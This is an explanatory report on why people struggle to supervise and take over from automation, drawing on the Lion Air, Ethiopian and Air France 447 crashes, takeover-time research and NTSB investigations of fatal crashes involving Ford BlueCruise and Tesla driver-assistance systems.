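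On flight 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The crew also saw messages that the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. They did not see a message pointing to the sensors, the common cause of these warnings, because that message worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator.

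The first officer told air traffic control that they had a "flight control problem". The captain asked him to run the unreliable airspeed checklist, but he took more than three and a half minutes to find it. The checklist also suited the problem poorly. Pilots were supposed to stabilise the aircraft before comparing its instruments, which was impossible while MCAS kept moving the tail. The two airspeed readings differed by about 15 knots, but the checklist classed them as unreliable only if they differed by more than 20.

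Meanwhile, the captain kept using a switch on the control column to bring the nose back up. According to the times in KNKT's account, MCAS activated more than 20 times in just over five minutes, and he mostly countered it. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer used the switch too briefly, and within a minute the stabiliser had moved too far for him to hold the nose up, although he pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force.

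Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in KNKT's report on the crash. Some concerned Boeing's design and its approval by US regulators. These included false assumptions about how pilots would respond, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). Others concerned maintenance. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor. KNKT could not confirm that the engineer who installed it had then tested it successfully. KNKT also criticised the crew's coordination and noted that the first officer had a record of difficulty handling aircraft.

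The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. So pilots could deal with the fault without knowing about MCAS. But KNKT points out that an engineer had told the earlier crew about the recent problems and repairs, which may have helped them identify the fault. There is no sign that the crew of flight 610 discussed the aircraft's earlier problems before they took off. One successful recovery is also weak evidence of how many crews would manage it.

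Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after another false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS. This crew had more information than the Lion Air pilots, because Boeing and the US aviation regulator had since told airlines that pilots should switch off the electric stabiliser motor in such a case. But the instructions were hard to carry out in time. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. The motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash mainly to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the investigators had given too little weight to how the crew managed speed and trim, the setting of the stabiliser.

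Boeing later changed how the sensors supply information to the cockpit and improved the manuals and training. Airbus aircraft have different automation, but the A320 crashes show that they have this problem too. Kahn and colleagues compare the two companies' design philosophies and conclude that each carries its own risks.

### How often the pattern recurs

Sheridan and Nadler's catalogue describes 38 failures in aircraft, ships, factories, hospitals and other settings. In at least six of them, people misunderstood which mode the automation was in or whether it was still working. Bangalore is one of these six or more cases, and the table lists the others.

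| Accident | What the automation was doing | What the crew expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed L-1011, Florida Everglades, 1972 | The autopilot was no longer holding altitude. | The crew were dealing with a landing-gear light and did not notice the descent. |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | The autopilot was holding a heading, while the navigation mode was armed but never became active. | The crew did not notice that they were drifting into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot the aircraft down. |
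| Airbus A300, Nagoya, 1994 | The autopilot was in go-around mode, trying to climb. | The pilots pushed the nose down to continue landing, which did not disconnect the autopilot. |
| *Royal Majesty*, off Nantucket, 1995 | The ship's navigation system had lost its satellite signal and was estimating its position. | The crew relied on the position it displayed. |
| Airbus A300, off Florida, 1997 | The autothrottle had disengaged. | The crew believed it was controlling speed, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled. |

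At Nagoya, the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise the nose while the pilots pushed on the control column to lower it. On Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose while the pilots tried to raise it. In both cases, the automation moved the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not overcome its effect with the column.

Sheridan and Nadler chose their 38 cases for the lessons they offered, so the six cases here can't be used to estimate an accident rate. They do show that the problem is not confined to one manufacturer, one kind of automation or even aircraft. Feary and Roth cite Boeing's review of 75 fatal commercial jet accidents from 2003 to 2012, most of which happened without a major component failure. That is consistent with problems between crews and automation, but some of those accidents had other causes, so the review does not show how common mode errors were.

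The Strasbourg estimate of one prolonged confusion per 100,000 flying hours is more direct, but it covers only one pair of modes on one type of aircraft, soon after airlines introduced it. At that rate, crews would have had about 14 such confusions in the 1.4 million hours A320s had flown by the end of 1992. The true number was probably higher, since the commission found that airlines and authorities were poor at collecting reports of such incidents. It also found that pilots made this error fairly often in training but usually caught it quickly.

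## Taking back control at short notice

The pilots of Air France 447 knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected, but they still lost control of the aircraft. Researchers call the return of control from a machine to its operator a takeover. The operator has to work out what is happening and do the job the machine was doing a moment earlier. That job is often harder than usual because a fault has forced the takeover. People who have only been watching, whom researchers describe as "out of the loop", tend to cope worse than people who were already doing the job.

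### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why takeovers go badly. It deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The machine usually gets the easy, frequent work that teaches people how the plant behaves, so operators face rare emergencies with little recent practice.

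Bainbridge identified skill at the controls as one of several things operators lose. Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct back and forth. Without practice, people become less able to judge the size and timing of each adjustment, so they have to make a change, wait for the result and correct it. If the plant then behaves oddly, it is hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's own correction caused it.

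Operators also need to know how the process works to deal with a fault that no procedure covers. People recall such knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She feared that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through manual control, which the next generation would not have.

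Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They formed predictions and plans, which helped them more than a list of readings. Someone who must act immediately has no time to develop these predictions and plans.

Automation can make the handover harder by hiding a problem as it develops. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can compensate for a fault until the fault becomes too large to correct. For example, a car that steers itself might compensate for a tyre that is losing air, so the driver would feel nothing until the car could no longer stay in its lane. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

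### Watching instead of doing

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's research. *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested part of it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

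Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. For example, people who approve a machine's route do not have to compare the alternatives themselves. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in memory, called the generation effect, in which people remember material better if they produced it themselves. This suggests that making operators look at the screen more often may not be enough to keep them ready to take over.

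*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment that compared different amounts of automated help. Participants used three camera views to move a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. They steered it by hand, steered it along a guidance line on the screen, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After practice, they completed six trials with correct guidance. In the seventh, wrong coordinates sent the arm towards a table, and the warning that should have sounded near obstacles also failed.

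While the guidance was correct, people were faster and more accurate with the line than without it, and did best with the autopilot. When the guidance first failed, in the seventh trial, people with the autopilot did worst, while those with the line did little worse than those with manual control. People using the line were still steering themselves, which may have helped them notice that the arm was going the wrong way. Wickens expects people to respond worse to a first, unexpected failure like this one than to later failures. Many other experiments include repeated failures, so their participants have reason to expect the next one.

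### Does more automation make failures worse?

More automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of them published in 2014. DOA stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a machine does more of the work within a stage of a task or also takes over later stages, such as deciding and acting.

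For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the systems by degree of automation and compared this order with the order of people's results, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if the two orders match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
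| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently results went in one direction and cannot be converted into seconds of delay or numbers of accidents. The experiments also disagreed, and only five of the nine on failure found that more automation made performance worse. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, awareness and workload both tended to rise with the degree of automation.

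The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only provides information with automation that also recommends or chooses an action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests leaving some decisions to the operator if takeovers are a serious concern. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, and the team looked for this difference after seeing the main results.

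Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, while workload and performance on failures did not change measurably. The results fitted doubts Jamieson and Skraaning had already raised about predicting what operators do in complex systems.

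Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear study:

- The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. The automated procedures kept working, so the crews did not have to take over from them.
- Only eight crews took part, which may have been too few to detect an effect on performance.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important. It did not ask about their current values, which operators need to know during a failure.
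- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and the study gave this result little weight.

In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning maintained that there was little evidence for the effect in complex work. They have a point about which failures matter, because many accidents begin with a fault in something the automation depends on. MCAS, for example, worked as Boeing had programmed it but acted on a false sensor reading. The nuclear study is therefore relevant to how crews handle plant faults with automated help. It is much weaker evidence about takeovers, because the automated procedures kept running and the crew never had to take over from them.

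Wickens also describes an experiment in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. They resolved far fewer conflicts the first time it gave wrong advice, so experience does not prevent performance from dropping when an aid first fails. But the experiment did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it cannot show that more automation makes the drop larger. The laboratory evidence for the trade-off is reasonably good, but nobody has established how large the trade-off is for trained crews doing familiar work.

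### The seconds after a takeover request

Suppose that a car is driving itself on a motorway while the driver reads a phone. A broken-down lorry blocks the lane ahead, and the car chimes to ask the driver to take over. The driver has to:

1. notice the chime;
2. look up at the road;
3. understand that the lane is blocked, and find out whether the next lane is free;
4. decide whether to brake or change lanes;
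5. brake or steer.

The driver also has to put their hands and feet back on the controls, and may do so before understanding the situation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence and combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event on the road if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

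Averages vary widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which people braked for a prominent red stop sign after 0.87 seconds, and another in which people with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. Several conditions were associated with longer takeover times:

- The driver was holding a device, such as a phone.
- The driver was doing another task that required looking away from the road.
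- The driver had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment.
- The car gave only a visual request, or none at all. Drivers responded faster to sound or vibration.
- The situation was less urgent.

The driver's age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusions by comparing conditions within studies, by comparing averages across studies, and by using a statistical model that combined the two. The comparisons within studies are the best evidence of cause because the experimenters changed one condition and kept the others the same.

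A long takeover time is not always a bad sign, because drivers with more time may use it to look around or may be in no hurry. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which gave average takeover times for the four most common time budgets. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation reaches its limit, for instance before the car would hit the lorry. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those averages and a speed of 70 mph, or about 31.3 metres a second.

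| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left | Distance left at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s | 58 m |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s | 61 m |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s | 104 m |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s | 124 m |

Drivers with a four-second budget took almost a second longer to respond than those with three seconds, so they had hardly any more time left to avoid a collision. The averages come from different experiments, so the longer budget may not be the only reason for the slower response. Drivers with six or seven seconds did have more time left after responding. Other reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and ten seconds adequate.

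Across all the studies in Eriksson and Stanton's review, drivers took an average of close to three seconds to take back control. At 70 mph, a car travels about 94 metres in that time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals could have taken much longer than the average, and that collisions come from these extremes.

Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which allows for a few very slow drivers. If a system gives drivers 7 seconds to take over, about 2 per cent of them will need longer, even though the average driver will have 4 seconds to spare. Zhang and colleagues also found more variation between drivers in conditions with longer average times, so a distraction that slows the average driver may delay the slowest drivers even more.

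The results may be optimistic for everyday driving. People in a simulator often take over several times within an hour or two and get faster at it, while a driver on the road may go months before the first takeover request. A car that requires the driver to watch the road may give no request before a crash.

Takeover time is also a poor measure of whether the driver understands the situation. A driver who swerves after two seconds without checking the next lane gets a better time than one who checks the mirror and steers after three. Some researchers therefore record when drivers look at the road, put their hands on the wheel and check their mirrors. Martens and Zhang note that their meta-analysis covered how quickly drivers took over but not how well. A driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know what is in the next lane, much as Bainbridge's operators could reach the controls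 before they understood what the plant was doing.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, based the account in its final report (2012) on the flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed two years after the crash.

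The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. About eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, tubes that measure air pressure so that computers can calculate airspeed. The calculated speeds became inconsistent, so the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode called alternate law, in which they no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

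| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot in the right-hand seat takes control. He soon begins to raise the nose, and the aircraft climbs. |
| About 10 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 46 s | The stall warning, which had sounded briefly at the start, begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full power but keeps the nose up. |
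| About 1 min | The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet, stalls and begins to fall. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. A few seconds later, the stall warning stops. |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. |

On Air France 447, the airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The aircraft had been flying steadily, so the pilots could have kept it safe by holding a suitable pitch and engine power until the readings recovered. Crews on other Airbus flights had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and continued safely. Flight 447's copilots did not call for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The pilot flying also had trouble keeping the wings level, because the aircraft responded more sharply to roll commands in alternate law.

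The pilots had a stall warning, an altimeter and a display of the aircraft's pitch, but no display of the angle of attack, which would have indicated the stall directly. The flight director bars disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning was also misleading later in the fall. It switched off when the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

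That design fault does not explain why the pilots failed to respond earlier, when the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. It thought the surprise of the disconnection had disrupted their teamwork, and noted that the copilots had not practised manual flying or the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude.

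The copilots noticed the disconnection and took the controls within seconds, but they never worked out what the aircraft was doing. The captain had even less information. When he came back, the aircraft was already falling with its nose up and its engines at high power, and he had missed the events that would have explained why.

### Which flying skills fade

The copilots of Air France 447 had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they may never have learned the skill that commentators often say they had forgotten. The remedy in that case would be proper instruction, rather than the occasional practice that may be enough to maintain a skill.

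In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested which skills airline pilots keep. Sixteen pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded their flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

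This supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected people to lose both their handling skills and their working knowledge, but these pilots had mostly kept their handling skills. Learning to fly takes many hours of repetition, which may make those skills last longer than the habit of working out a position without a map. The experiment did not follow the same pilots over several years, so it cannot show how much of each skill they had lost. It also cannot show that mind wandering caused the poorer results, since pilots with weaker skills may also find it harder to follow what the automation is doing.

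The results suggest that a few extra landings by hand would leave much of the problem unsolved. Landing manually in good weather with every instrument working gives a pilot no practice at recognising a false airspeed reading or a stall at 38,000 feet.

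## Drivers who supervise cars that steer themselves

Many cars now steer and control their own speed on the motorway while the driver watches the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes this as Level 2, or partial driving automation. In most takeover experiments, the car warns the driver to take over. But a car with partial automation can only warn about problems that its sensors have detected, so the driver has to notice any others without a warning.

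### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

BlueCruise, Ford's version, combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, with steering that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on motorways that Ford has approved and mapped. They must still watch the road, and a camera on the steering column triggers an alert if they look away for more than five continuous seconds. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the source of these details, investigates two crashes in which cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles.

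Such systems have trouble recognizing stationary vehicles because radar measures speed well but can mistake a bridge or a road sign for a stopped car. Braking for every bridge would endanger the traffic behind, so Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, unless the sensors have already detected them moving. The owner's manual does not mention this.

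Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, can still act at higher speeds, but only when the combined camera and radar data reach 5 on a confidence scale from 0 to 5. At 70 mph the car has to identify an obstacle from far away, where its sensors are less reliable. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the required confidence for a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed. By setting the threshold this high, Ford accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, a trade-off that any alarm threshold involves.

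Buyers could not have learned this from safety ratings. The Mach-E, the model in both crashes, did well in tests of automatic braking for a stopped car, but the American tests ran at 25 mph and the European ones at no more than about 50 mph. A stricter US standard, which carmakers do not yet have to meet, requires cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph. At higher speeds, the car only has to apply the brakes, but slowing down could still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking where a car doing 62 mph would need to begin to stop in time. It cites a study of American crashes that put the risk of serious or fatal injury at 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph.

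### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9.48 p.m., a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at almost 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. It hit the back of a Honda that was stopped in the same lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or swerved. Emergency braking was switched on but did not activate.

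The road was dry, straight and lit, and gave a clear view of the Honda from about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, did not remember seeing any lights, but she changed lanes in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver in the Ford would also have had enough time to see the danger and start to avoid it.

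The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The car alerted him twice for looking away from the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. It also recorded where he looked in the last five seconds. The distances in the table are calculated from the car's speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda at the start | Where the driver was looking |
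|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 167 m | Central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 m | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 m | Central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 m | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 m | Central screen |
| 0.2 s to impact | 7 m | Road |

He looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. The first glance came close to his last chance to stop. From 120 metres, a driver braking as hard as the tyres allowed would just have stopped in time after reacting in 1.5 seconds, but not after reacting in two. Changing lanes would have needed less room. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." No alert sounded in these five seconds because each glance at the road reset the timer, and the system recorded him as attentive.

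Experiments help explain how he could look towards a car three times and not respond to it. In one cited by the NTSB, people watching very short clips of road scenes missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has little reason to expect a stopped car, and must judge from its growing size that it is not moving. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

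The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, and attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. The system's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position also contributed. The Honda's driver had an alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

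The gaze record is direct evidence that the driver was distracted, but his overreliance on the automation has to be inferred. He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, so he probably knew what BlueCruise did, and he went back to the screen after two alerts. But people also look at navigation screens in cars they steer themselves, and nobody knows how this man would have behaved in one. A driver who steers by hand and looks at the road for one second in five is likely to drift out of the lane and notice it, but BlueCruise kept this car in its lane.

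### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3.16 in the morning, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was doing 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where road works had reduced the limit from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver as he stood beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver as he was getting out. Again, neither the Mach-E's driver nor its automation braked or steered to avoid the crash.

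The scene was darker than in San Antonio because the stopped cars were between two street lamps that cast little direct light on them. A man passing in the next lane saw hazard lights flashing. The shape of the road let a driver see at least 160 metres ahead, about five seconds at the Ford's speed. But another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles just before the crash, and it may have hidden them from the Ford for part of that time.

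Data from the Ford show that the automation was tracking a moving vehicle two seconds before impact. This was probably the car that had swerved. The automation then detected nothing ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it detected a stationary vehicle with a confidence of zero. It requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late to help even if the warning reached the driver.

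Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the 23-year-old driver received an alert for looking away. For the last five seconds, the camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, phone-like object near the top of the steering wheel. When the NTSB tested another Mach-E with a person looking at a phone in the same position, the system recorded the person as looking at the road.

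According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have made worse, and distraction, probably by the phone. The agency attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to make the automation limit that speed as contributing factors. These factors explain different parts of what happened, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

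Alcohol is the best documented factor. The NTSB worked back from a hospital test to estimate that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Someone that drunk may fail to react with or without automation. Alcohol may also have affected her decisions to drive fast and pick up the phone. The contribution of cannabis is uncertain because the blood sample that contained it had no recorded collection time.

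Phone use would explain how she could face forward with her eyes open and still not respond. The evidence for it is one photograph and the later test. Phone records rule out a call or text message at the time, but investigators could not examine the phone for other use.

The car's speed did harm wherever she was looking. At 45 mph, her view along the same stretch of road would have lasted nearly eight seconds instead of five. The car would also have been within the range of speeds at which testers had shown that its braking worked. BlueCruise allowed the higher speed. The car could read speed-limit signs and adjust its cruising speed, but she could use BlueCruise without this function, and the NTSB inferred from the car's speed that the function was off. Even with it on, she could have chosen a setting that allowed 65 mph in the 45 mph zone.

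Overreliance has the weakest support of the four. The NTSB inferred it from the earlier alert and from the way she seems to have held the phone, which avoided further alerts. It did not interview her and could not find out how well she knew the system. Overreliance would explain why she felt able to focus on her phone at 72 mph, but a drunk driver may do the same in an ordinary car. The San Antonio crash is a better case for studying how automation affects attention, because police there saw no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated.

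### Earlier crashes and the limits of a first report

The NTSB had found a similar pattern in four earlier crashes of Teslas using Autopilot, the company's partial automation. The first, near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, was also the first fatal crash of a partially automated car in the United States. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car detected force from the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. The driver who died at Mountain View, California, in March 2018 had been playing a game on his phone. The other two crashes were at Culver City, California, in January 2018 and Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Homendy says in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that the Delray Beach crash closely resembled the one at Williston and that overreliance played a role in all four.

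Apart from the phone game, the NTSB's main evidence that these drivers were not paying attention was that they had failed to respond to obvious hazards. This is close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to, in which a state of mind is used to explain a missed hazard when the only evidence for that state of mind is the missed hazard itself. The gaze record from San Antonio is better evidence because it is independent of the outcome.

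In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was paying an operator to sit behind the wheel and watch the road. The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly.

People sometimes blame automation for a crash before anyone has read the data. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, Texas, continued straight where the road ended at a junction, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that a driver-assistance feature was on, according to Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*. Local authorities at first reported the same, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

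The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name is a Level 2 system. But according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

The accelerator record is strong evidence that the software did not choose the speed, but it does not show why the driver pressed the pedal. A driver who meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal could leave the same record as one who meant to go faster, and the NTSB's preliminary report gives no probable cause. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, reports the finding as suggesting that the software was not to blame, which is reasonable with respect to the speed.

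### Whether drivers look away more

A few crashes cannot show how most people use these systems, so researchers record drivers in everyday traffic. The NTSB cites several such studies, published between 2019 and 2025. They found that drivers use phones and screens more when partial automation is on than when they drive by hand. Drivers also glance away from the road for longer on average, and their longest glances are longer.

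In a 2025 study by Mueller and others, drivers used a system that required them to keep their hands on the wheel. On average, they took their hands off long enough to trigger a first warning once every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Homendy describes a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and used the gaps between them for other activities.

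Better automation may make this worse. Reagan and others found in 2025 that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with later versions of one manufacturer's system than with earlier ones. The later versions could steer for longer without interruption, so the result fits the theory that uneventful use reduces checking. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes of car with partial automation, those who were more comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving also reported doing more things unrelated to driving. The share who were comfortable treating it that way ranged from 12 per cent for one make to 52 per cent for another.

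Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, which weakens these comparisons. They may prefer easy stretches of road, where they would be more inclined to pick up a phone even if they were driving by hand. The NTSB notes research suggesting that drivers turn to other tasks when they think the risk is low. Some of the difference may therefore come from the road rather than the automation. Distraction is still dangerous on easy roads, as the driver in San Antonio came upon a stationary car on a straight, quiet motorway.

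Keeping drivers' eyes on the road would solve only part of the problem. The NTSB cites 2018 research by Victor and others on drivers who see a hazard ahead but do not act, because they expect the car to deal with it.

### Whether the systems prevent crashes

Good evidence supports automatic braking. Homendy cites an IIHS finding that cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 50 per cent fewer rear-end crashes. Many cars with partial automation already have both features, so partial automation should be judged on whether automated steering and speed control add any further safety benefit.

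In 2024, Cicchino of IIHS compared cars that had partial automation (Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017) with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates after adjustment for differences such as headlight quality. IIHS concluded that such systems are mainly a convenience. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, agrees and warns manufacturers to be careful about presenting automation as the answer to road deaths. She uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids the automatic steering because she knows she would get distracted.

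The IIHS result is weaker evidence than it may sound, because it compares cars that have the feature with cars that do not, and drivers may leave the feature off most of the time. Suppose that they use it for a tenth of their driving, that a tenth of their crashes would normally happen then, and that it prevents a fifth of those. Their total would fall by only 2 per cent. A change that small, whether a decrease or an increase, would be very hard to detect. The cars in the study also predate BlueCruise. The finding is a good reason to doubt claims of a large safety benefit, but it does not show that the systems have no effect.

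Ford says in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* that its system is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention, and that drivers have safely traveled more than half a billion miles with it. The first claim excludes the main problem by assuming that drivers pay attention, since the studies of everyday driving suggest that people pay less attention when such systems are on.

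The mileage is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. By the newspaper's count, Ford had reported three fatal crashes in which its automation may have been on. Three in half a billion miles is about one per 170 million. With so few crashes, that rate is uncertain, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one fatal crash per 57 million miles to one per 800 million. To judge whether BlueCruise is safer, Ford would also need the rate for similar cars driven without it on the same motorways, since motorways are safer than most other roads.

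Ford's own research showed early on that people could misunderstand the technology. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford tested a rival system from General Motors and found that 80 per cent of participants missed critical cues when it disengaged. A quarter thought the car could keep steering if the lane markings disappeared. In Ford studies from 2019, more than half of participants pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed the car would correct a drift out of its lane. Pilots' mode errors often begin with similar misunderstandings. Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and alert wording, and has seen no sign of confusion since the launch.

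### Why crash counts are incomplete

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report crashes in which partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A manufacturer can only report a crash it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford's cars send it data, but the data don't show whether an airbag has inflated.

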